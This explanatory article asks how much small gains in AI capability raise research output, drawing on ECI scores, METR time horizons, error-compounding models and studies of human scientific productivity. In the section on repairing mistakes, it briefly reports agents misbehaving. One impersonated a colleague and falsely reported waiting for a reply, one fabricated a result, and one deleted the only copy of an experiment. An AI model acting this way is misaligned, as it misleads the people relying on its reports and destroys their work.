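# How much small gains in AI research ability raise research output

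## What does it mean for output to rise faster than ability?

AI systems now do part of the work of research, including writing code, running experiments and working on proofs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use them to help build the next AI systems. When a system improves, the people who work with it usually get more done, but the percentage gain in finished research may be several times larger than the gain in the system, or a small fraction of it. Economists call the ratio of these two percentage changes an elasticity. It matters most in AI research, where a better system helps to build its successor, so part of the gain carries over to the next system.

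Suppose a laboratory of fifty researchers does its programming and runs its experiments with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, and switches to Claude Opus 4.8 when it comes out six weeks later. The laboratory's staff, working hours and budget stay the same. The new model scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite measure that the research institute Epoch AI maintains, at 157.7 against 155.9. The two scores are not enough to work out how much more research the laboratory will finish over the next year. One also has to decide what counts as finished research, what "the same effort" covers, and how big a step 1.8 points is.

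### Output, effort and elasticity

Research output means usable results, such as improvements that work and findings that are correct. AI easily increases the number of drafts, papers and lines of code, but these don't count as output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Ability means how well an AI system performs research tasks, as far as tests can measure it.

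*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output *Y* caused by a one-percent change in an input *X*, with the other inputs held fixed. This is ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X*, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. Suppose a model's ability rises by 10 percent, on some scale where percentages make sense. If the laboratory's yearly output goes from 100 usable results to 115, the elasticity is about 1.5 and output has risen faster than ability. If output goes from 100 to 104, the elasticity is about 0.4. Even with an elasticity below one, a large improvement in ability can produce a good deal of extra research. At a constant elasticity of 0.4, doubling ability raises output by about a third.

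Fixed effort means that human hours and the money spent on AI and experiments stay constant. Research effort, by contrast, is a single quantity in which Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. It can grow while hours and money stay constant, because the same fifty people and the same chips provide more research effort when the model is better. On this account, a gain in capability affects output in two steps. It raises research effort, which then produces results at a rate that may fall as the easy improvements run out.

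Uplift, a term common in company reports and surveys, is how many times as much work a person does with AI help as without it. Most uplift figures are people's own estimates. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI improves their productivity.

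Uplift compares AI with no AI, while the elasticity compares a better AI with a slightly worse one. If uplift is 2 both before and after the switch to Opus 4.8, the new model has added nothing. Uplift also describes one person's work, which may not be what limits the laboratory's output. Staff at Anthropic put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of METR's eleven-week investigation of the company in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. The baselines differ, since Anthropic's researchers already had AI help a year earlier, but that accounts for little of the gap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence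 and noted that individual gains do not equal acceleration of the whole company. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most.

### The same hours or the same money

Whether a new model raises a laboratory's output can depend on whether the laboratory holds its staff's hours or its total spending fixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scored 7 points higher on coding than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost $7.09 per task, about 15 percent more. A budget of $10,000 therefore covers about 1,410 tasks with Astra, compared with 1,620 with Sol. A laboratory that fixes only its hours can pay the difference and keep the whole benefit. If it also fixes its spending on AI, the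 share of usable attempts must rise by 15 percent, for example from 40 in a hundred to 46, before it gains anything. A laboratory switching from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 would instead save money, because Astra matched that model's coding score at about 40 percent less per task.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget, in dollars, at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. The budget includes wages, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. The AI is cheaper than the human only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tried this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible and got horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The human side of the comparison is based on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model, and METR calls it very uncertain.

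The right way to count the effort behind each improvement depends on which input is scarce. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls, and that progress then speeds up in calendar time if human effort was the limit.

### A better system or more copies of it

A laboratory can also get more from AI without a better model by using more inference compute, the computing power that runs models after training. Cunningham and colleagues represent model improvements and inference compute separately in their equations. Sunehag similarly distinguishes "grasp", the performance a system reaches for a given amount of work, from "grind", success through sheer quantity of work. His example of large-scale computation is OpenAI's September 2026 report that about 10,000 agents had produced a proof concerning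 the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a result does not by itself show how much a better model contributed and how much the computing power did.

If effort is held fixed, the laboratory of fifty gets the better model but no extra copies. Model quality and the number of copies still interact, because a better model makes every copy more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect that slow growth in inference compute could limit the benefit of better models. Even the ranking of two systems can depend on how much computation they get. Sunehag notes that one chess engine may play better with little computation, while another gains more from a large amount.

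A better model may help a researcher or carry out research on its own. When it helps, the researcher gets more done each day, but their hours still limit the total. When it works alone, the number of copies the budget can run and the laboratory's capacity to use the results limit its contribution. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

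### Two measures of capability

No single test covers the whole range of models, because weak models fail all of a hard test and strong ones solve all of an easy one. The ECI therefore combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. According to Epoch AI, a statistical fit places the models on one scale of ability and estimates how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between two models is meaningful, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper that introduced the method, used a different scale. On that scale, the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year, as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 12.4 points on today's scale.

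The improvement in the example is smaller than the uncertainty in either model's score. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 154.1 to 157.7 for Opus 4.7 and from 155.6 to 159.8 for Opus 4.8.

METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces it from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks hard enough to establish an upper limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached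 roughly 16 hours, at the edge of the range, where estimates are noisy. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Both measures rest largely on well-defined tasks with answers that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons that forecasters extrapolate from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. A gap that wide is a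 good reason not to assume that a given percentage on the tests means the same percentage in the laboratory, though it does not prove that improvement on the tests is illusory.

### How small is a small improvement?

One answer is to convert ECI points into calendar time. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or, in another of its analyses, by about 15 a year since April 2024. One point is then about three and a half weeks of frontier progress, and the 1.8 points between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are a little over six weeks, close to the actual gap between their releases. The conversion may differ inside one company. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the trend in METR's chart at 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index, which makes a point equal to less than two weeks.

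The same 1.8-point gain looks different when measured by task length. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success, so one point lengthens the horizon by about 15 percent and 1.8 points by about 28 percent. The matching change in reliability is very small. If a model gets each small step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, raising that rate to 99.2 percent lengthens the horizon by 28 percent, and raising it to 99.5 percent doubles the horizon.

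Whether output rises "faster than ability" depends on these differences. Suppose the laboratory's output grows by 5 percent after the switch. The table shows the resulting elasticity on three scales. The 5 percent and 99 percent figures are illustrative.

| Scale for capability | Change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | Elasticity if output rises 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, by the rule Naam cites | +28% | about 0.2 |
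| ECI score as printed | +1.2% | about 4 |
| Success rate per step, starting at 99% | +0.2% | about 22 |

The laboratory, the models and the extra research are the same in every row. The ECI figure is the least meaningful of the three because the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the elasticity would be about 1.5. For the ECI, the percentage gain in output per point is a safer measure, and here it is a little under 3 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current return in AI research this way, at very roughly 9 percent more research productivity per point.

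The choice of scale for capability doesn't affect the result when the whole feedback loop is considered. Better algorithms raise capability, and capability raises the research effort that finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along this loop. Capability appears in the product once as an output and once as an input, so a change of scale that raises one elasticity lowers the other in proportion and leaves the product unchanged. Whether AI research speeds itself up therefore doesn't depend on how capability is measured, but the claim that "a modest gain in ability produced a large gain in output" needs a stated scale.

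Even with the scale settled, the relation between ability and output is poorly known. In a METR note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they co-wrote, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of model capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. Some factors make the gain in output larger. A model that makes fewer mistakes can finish long projects that an earlier one could not, and once a model is reliable enough, a researcher can hand it a whole task and work on something else. Other factors make the gain smaller. People must check the AI's work and do the parts of research it cannot do, experiments must wait for computing power, and the next improvement becomes harder to find. Cunningham and Whitfill name several such limits that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing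 power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

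## Why can a slightly lower error rate make much longer projects possible?

A research project is a long series of steps, and one early mistake, such as a mislabelled column of data, can spoil everything that follows. The simplest model assumes that a project has *n* steps, that an AI system gets each one right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that nobody can repair a mistake. The project then succeeds only if every step does, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ.

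The system completes a project of *n* steps half the time when *p*ⁿ = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). At a 99 percent success rate per step, this is about 69 steps, at 99.5 percent about 138, and at 99.9 percent about 693. When *p* is close to one, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent means making half as many mistakes, which may be hard to achieve even though the success rate rises by only half a percentage point.

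The chance of finishing a project of fixed length can rise by much more than a factor of two. The figures below are illustrative.

| Steps in the project | Chance of finishing at 99% per step | At 99.5% per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 1.05 times |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 1.7 times |
| 138 | 25% | 50% | 2 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 12 times |

If a project has *n* steps, each with an independent chance *p* of success, and all must succeed, then a small percentage increase in *p* raises the chance of finishing by about *n* times that percentage. On a 500-step project, raising *p* by a hundredth of a percent raises the chance of finishing by about 5 percent. Once the project is nearly certain to succeed, further gains are small because *p* has little room left to rise. A system with 99.9 percent success per step finishes about 90 percent of 100-step projects, so a perfect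 system would finish only about a tenth more.

A large relative improvement in the chance of success can still add very few finished projects. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.5 percent multiplies a 2,000-step project's chance of success by more than 20,000, but that chance is still below one in 20,000. The number of finished projects per hundred attempts rises most for projects of about 138 steps. The better model would add about 5 percent to the output of a laboratory that used it only for ten-step jobs, and could double the output of one that used it for 138-step jobs.

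### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is. A system that gets a single step right half the time must reach 71 percent accuracy per step to complete two steps half the time. For 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, it needs 84, 92, 96 and 98 percent. Each doubling of length takes a smaller improvement than the one before, so scores on a single-step test would level off while the length of tasks the system could complete kept doubling.

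The experiment removes the need for planning and knowledge, so only execution can go wrong. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. In the Qwen3 and Gemma3 model families, all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But without written-out reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

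Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did far better. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply success rates of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent per word. On that assumption, an advantage of about 0.04 percentage points per word was enough for GPT-5 to add up five times as many words as Claude 4 Sonnet.

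The task Sinha and colleagues used, adding numbers, is very different from research. They regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because in those an agent chooses among many actions and its plan affects how hard each step is.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant *p*. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models without reasoning were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more new ones the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong answers,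 the most likely continuation may be another wrong answer. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Mistakes also cluster when agents do more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering and computer use, where every step had a label, the next step after a wrong one was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

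If a single mistake ruins a project, as in the basic model, more projects succeed when mistakes cluster than when the same number are spread out, because mistakes after the first do no further harm. For example, if 100-step projects average one mistake each and the mistakes are independent, 37 percent of projects have none. If the mistakes come in bursts of five, there is only one burst per five projects on average, and 82 percent of projects have none. An estimate based on the average error rate over whole runs can therefore understate how far a system gets before its first mistake. Clustering becomes harmful when mistakes can be repaired, because a system that has made one mistake is then less likely to recover.

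*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and infers that errors are positively correlated. This explanation is doubtful because positive correlation alone would normally make error-free runs more common. The faster fall needs another cause, such as a first mistake becoming more likely as a run goes on, or longer tasks having harder steps.

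Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them small or old, on synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps. A constant error rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. It fit less well when an agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87 percent of 8-step chains but only 13 percent of 16-step chains, where a constant error rate would predict 76 percent. The success rates are rough, since they are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each.

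Shortening the history also had opposite effects in the two experiments. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by deleting older turns, which removed the earlier errors. When Mittal shortened the history, success fell more steeply. In the running-sum task, the model needs only the latest total from the history, but an agent partway through a research project may need the reasoning from a much earlier step.

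### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the constant-rate model to METR's time-horizon data, which then covered 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. He measured task length in minutes of skilled human work instead of steps, and assumed the same chance of failure in each minute. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and METR's 50 percent horizon is the system's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a system with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

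Under the model, a system's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50 percent horizon. METR had measured these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model's 99 percent horizon is only about one-seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, so a system that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

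People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. The figures also combine people of different ability, which would make success fall more slowly with task length even if each person's failure rate were constant.

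In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how that risk changes. The risk is constant if *k* is one and falls over the course of the task if *k* is lower. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's own type of curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long.

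### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task affects how much longer a better model's projects can be. On a Weibull curve, the accumulated risk over a task of length *t* grows in proportion to *t*ᵏ. If a better model halves the risk at every point, the feasible length grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*k*. That factor is 2 when risk is constant (*k* = 1), 3.2 when it falls with *k* = 0.6, and only 1.4 when it rises with *k* = 2. A lower error rate would therefore be more valuable than the basic model suggests if risk falls, and less valuable if it rises.

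Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success rate against task length cannot establish that the risk of failure per step falls as a task goes on. This is because some tasks are easier than others of the same length, a problem Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose a system has a constant success rate of 99.9 percent per step on half of all tasks and 98 percent on the other half. It completes 52 percent of 100-step tasks and 42 percent of 200-step tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 52 percent at 100 steps would give only 27 percent at 200. The risk per step seems to fall, but only because nearly all the successes at 200 steps are on the easier tasks.

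Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, a system is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. If it completes the two-hour task less often than that, risk per hour rises with task length. In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. In the older data release, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer release, they pointed to rising risk for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release whose length came from timing people, they no longer pointed to rising risk for any leading model.

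Zhao's median estimates for the leading models correspond to a *k* of about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer one. At those values, halving the risk lengthens feasible tasks by only 30 to 45 percent, and doubling their length requires cutting the risk to about a quarter or less. The estimates depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, above all that repeated runs don't share a hidden cause of success or failure. They also don't establish that agents get worse as they work, because longer tasks may contain problems that are harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests. The effect on feasible length would be the same in either case.

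Random mistakes may cause fewer failures than the basic model implies. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent. So for many tasks, the system either can do the work or cannot, and a better model helps by gaining an ability it lacked. Average scores can also rise without much gain in consistency. *New Paper*, a post introducing research on the reliability of AI agents, reports that accuracy on two benchmarks improved substantially over 18 months while reliability improved only modestly.

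### When agents can repair their mistakes

If a system corrects a share *r* of its mistakes, only the rest are fatal, so the error rate in the basic model falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). With 99 percent success per step and 90 percent repair, the half-success length is 693 steps instead of 69. Raising repair from 90 to 95 percent doubles that length, while raising it from 30 to 35 percent adds only about 8 percent.

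A lower error rate also helps less when a system can repair most of its errors. In the illustrative 500-step project, a system that succeeds at 99 percent of steps and repairs 90 percent of its errors finishes 61 percent of the time. Halving its error rate raises this to 78 percent, which is 1.3 times as often. If no repair is possible, halving the error rate makes the system finish twelve times as often.

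Real agents seem to be much closer to the low end. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5 percent of cases, and in 38.5 percent they never detected the mistake. Recovery depended a lot on feedback from the environment. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered because the programming environment exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

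*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The paper also analyses 95 other failed runs, in which the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of these runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Claude annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents correct their errors. The results do suggest that agents fail to use information they already have, so improving error correction may not always require more testing or data.

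Longer tasks could in principle help, because they give an agent more time to recover from mistakes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that departures from the usual route to a solution do somewhat less damage in longer tasks, though the correlation is weak. It also finds that agents retried the same failed tool in about 47 percent of error events, in both successful and failed runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically off course, with no reliable way to predict which.

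Telling a model to check itself did not solve the problem in the running-sum experiment. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors during the checks. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly.

A separately trained checker was more useful. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of several runs by the same agent. This raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, but only from 50.1 to 53.2 percent on BixBench, a set of biological data analysis tasks. Part of the gain comes from extra inference compute, because the agent has to run several times on each task.

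### Steps with no clear right answer

The basic model works only if every step is either right or wrong, like the answers in METR's automatically scored tasks. Research also involves choosing a question, deciding what to compare a new method with, and judging whether an odd result is worth a week's work. A mediocre choice here may make the project less valuable without ruining it, so multiplying success rates exaggerates the damage.

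Research can also succeed despite dead ends. Suppose a laboratory can try ten independent approaches to a problem, each with a 20 percent chance of working, and needs only one to work. Its chance of success is 89 percent. If a better model raises each approach's chance to 22 percent, the laboratory's chance rises to 92 percent, a relative gain of about 3 percent. If the project needed all ten to work, the same improvement would multiply its chance of success by 2.6. The effect of a small improvement therefore depends on whether a project needs every part to succeed or only one.

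Trying several approaches helps only if somebody can tell which one worked. Rahman and colleagues warn that a false scientific result produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to go back. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had made up a result instead of computing it. In another, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. With so little feedback, agents repair few such mistakes, and a project can end with a wrong finding, which adds nothing to research output.

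## What do differences between human researchers suggest?

A few human researchers produce many times as much research as the typical one, although they do not seem to be many times as clever. If small differences in ability cause these large differences in output, a slightly better AI system might also produce far more research than its predecessor. Forecasters use this argument to estimate the value of better AI researchers. The argument depends on how much of the gap in output between people comes from ability, and on whether AI systems differ from one another in the way people do.

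### Eight abilities that multiply

William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) reports that some staff at large laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in simpler activities, such as running a mile. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical distribution from the laboratories Shockley studied, which belonged to governments, companies and universities. Over four years, more than a third of the staff published nothing, while a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

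Shockley's explanation was that a scientist needs several abilities to publish a paper, and that a weakness in any of them reduces the benefit of all the others. He listed eight:

- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write it up
- writing adequately
- learning from criticism
- having the determination to submit the paper to a journal
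- persisting with the changes the journal asks for

A scientist's publication rate is then roughly the product of eight factors, much as the chance of finishing a long task is the product of the chances of completing each step. Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), and someone who is 10 percent better publishes about 2.1 times as much. If all eight factors improve by the same very small percentage, output rises by about eight times that percentage (an elasticity of eight).

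The same idea explains the lopsided distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve, so the rate itself has a long upper tail.

These large ratios require a scientist to be better at all eight abilities. One who is 50 percent better at two of them and average at the rest publishes only 2.25 times as much as an average scientist. Suppose, for illustration, that being one standard deviation better at any one ability multiplies output by 1.2. A scientist whose output is one standard deviation above the median then publishes about 1.7 times as much as the median scientist if the eight abilities are unrelated, and about 4.3 times as much if people who are good at one are always equally good at the others.

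If each factor is the chance of getting past one stage, the possible improvement is also limited, because no chance can exceed 100 percent. A scientist who already submits 90 percent of finished papers can improve at that stage by at most 11 percent. One scientist can be 50 percent better than another at all eight stages only if the weaker scientist's chance of getting past each stage is two-thirds or less.

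Shockley's other model concerns how many ideas a person can keep in mind at once. Suppose an invention combines four ideas. Someone who can hold four ideas can consider one combination, someone who can hold five can consider five, and someone who can hold six can consider fifteen. Being able to hold one more idea therefore makes the first person five times as likely to find the right combination.

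Shockley started from the differences in output and showed that small differences in these abilities could produce them, but he didn't measure the abilities. He also took the bell curve as a sign of a fundamental mental attribute, which goes well beyond his data. He later turned to eugenics, and the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* finds roots of those views in the 1957 paper.

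### Could the same pattern arise without differences in ability?

Three decades before Shockley, the mathematician Alfred Lotka found a similar concentration among chemists. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, Lotka (1926) counted the entries under the 6,891 names beginning with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*. About 58 percent of the chemists had a single entry. About a quarter as many had two entries and about a ninth as many had three, so the number of people with *n* entries fell roughly as 1/*n*². By the counts in his table, the 7 percent of chemists with ten or more entries had about 45 percent of all entries.

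Many papers are worth little. Lotka partly addressed this problem by also counting 1,325 names in a short history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900. In that history, 59 percent of the names appeared once, and the number of names appearing *n* times again fell almost exactly as 1/*n*². So the concentration is not just a result of some people publishing a lot of trivial papers.

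But it may not come from ability either. Lotka warned that the shape of such a distribution reveals little or nothing about its cause. Early success brings funding, collaborators, students and a reputation, all of which make the next success easier. Suppose that all of Lotka's chemists were equally able, and that each new entry had a 30 percent chance of going to a newcomer, which matches his average of 3.3 entries per person. Otherwise it would go to an existing author, with a probability proportional to the number of entries that author already had. In the long run, 59 percent of authors would have one entry and just under 5 percent would have ten or more. The real figures were 58 and 7 percent. So a process with no differences in ability comes close to Lotka's data, though it produces too few highly prolific authors.

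Publication counts also exaggerate the differences between researchers when they credit joint work to one person. Lotka credited every joint paper to its senior author. The most prolific chemist in his sample, Abderhalden, had 346 entries in ten years, which Lotka noted were not the work of one person unassisted. If a laboratory replaced a scientist like this with someone of average ability but kept the assistants and the funding, its output would fall much less than the publication record suggests.

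Even if ability explained all the differences in output between people working at the same time, output might not rise as much when everybody improves. *Productivity of a scientist* reports on an analysis of over 53 million authors and close to 90 million papers, which found that the number of papers per scientist stayed quite stable over the past century, even though scientists' instruments and computers improved enormously. The average paper may now contain more, or discoveries may have become harder to make. Either way, differences in paper counts between colleagues are a poor guide to how better tools affect the whole field.

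### Small differences and large rewards

Income is even more concentrated than publication in some professions. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why the best performers earn so much more than those just below them, even though "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" (quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*). Customers prefer the best because several mediocre performances do not add up to one outstanding one. A performer can also often serve many more customers at little extra cost, for example by selling recordings, so the best can supply most of the market.

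Suppose a million listeners each buy one piano recording, and one pianist is 5 percent better than the next. At equal prices, they may all buy the better pianist's recording, leaving the other pianist with no sales. Without the better pianist, they would have bought the other recording and enjoyed it 5 percent less. The pianists' incomes therefore differ enormously even though the better one improves what listeners get by only 5 percent.

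Scientists compete for credit in a similar way. A researcher who publishes a discovery a month before a rival may receive nearly all the recognition, even though the world would have had the discovery only a month later without them. Prizes, citations and salaries therefore exaggerate how much research would be lost without the winner.

A slightly better result can still be valuable if it is widely used. A training method that is 1 percent more efficient than the next best saves $10 million for a company that spends $1 billion on training, and $100 million for one that spends $10 billion. But if effort is fixed, Rosen's argument gives no reason to expect output to rise faster than ability.

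Rewards can also affect who gets resources. If a laboratory doubles its best researcher's computing power for experiments, that researcher actually produces more. But if the budget is fixed, the extra computing power comes from colleagues, so the laboratory gains only the difference between what the best researcher produces with it and what the colleagues would have produced.

The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein to argue that small gains in ability matter most at the very top. In 1905, Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. The post describes him as only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, though he achieved far more. One reader replied that anyone slightly ahead of everybody else will be first to many discoveries, so being first shows almost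 nothing about what intelligence can do in absolute terms. Another thought Einstein's advantage was unusual creativity rather than greater brainpower, in which case he was not just slightly better at the same thing.

The advantage of being first could also apply to AI. A system more capable than any earlier researcher could find ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it, and even the easier ones among them would not have been found yet. One could test whether this happens among people by comparing the best researcher in a field with the tenth best, instead of with the typical one. If being first matters a lot, the gap between the two should be surprisingly large.

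### How forecasters convert quality into numbers

Forecasts of AI progress need a way to compare better AI researchers with more copies of the existing ones. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, converts an improvement in quality into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. In its worked example, raising every researcher's productivity by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers. Tripling the number makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because each additional researcher adds less than the one before. In this example, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.37.

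Forethought then assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by the same factor of 1.5. Six standard deviations would make progress about 11 times as fast, the same effect as having 729 times as many researchers. Taken literally, this is absurd, since perhaps no number of average physicists could do what one genius can. Forethought accepts this and treats the extra researchers as a unit of measurement. The method needs a good estimate for the first standard deviation, which data on people can help provide. It also needs returns to stay constant beyond that, and data on people provide little evidence about whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues also use an exponent for the quality of AI researchers in their 2026 calibration.

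Much of this quality may consist of research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. A laboratory with limited computing power can run only so many experiments, so researchers with better taste learn more from the same number. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, surveyed researchers at AI laboratories and estimated that a real laboratory would make 2.5 times as much progress if top researchers replaced its staff. For a laboratory that had employed only median researchers, the estimate is 6.25 times as much. The best researchers may also be better at coding or at working with others, so taste may not account for the whole gain.

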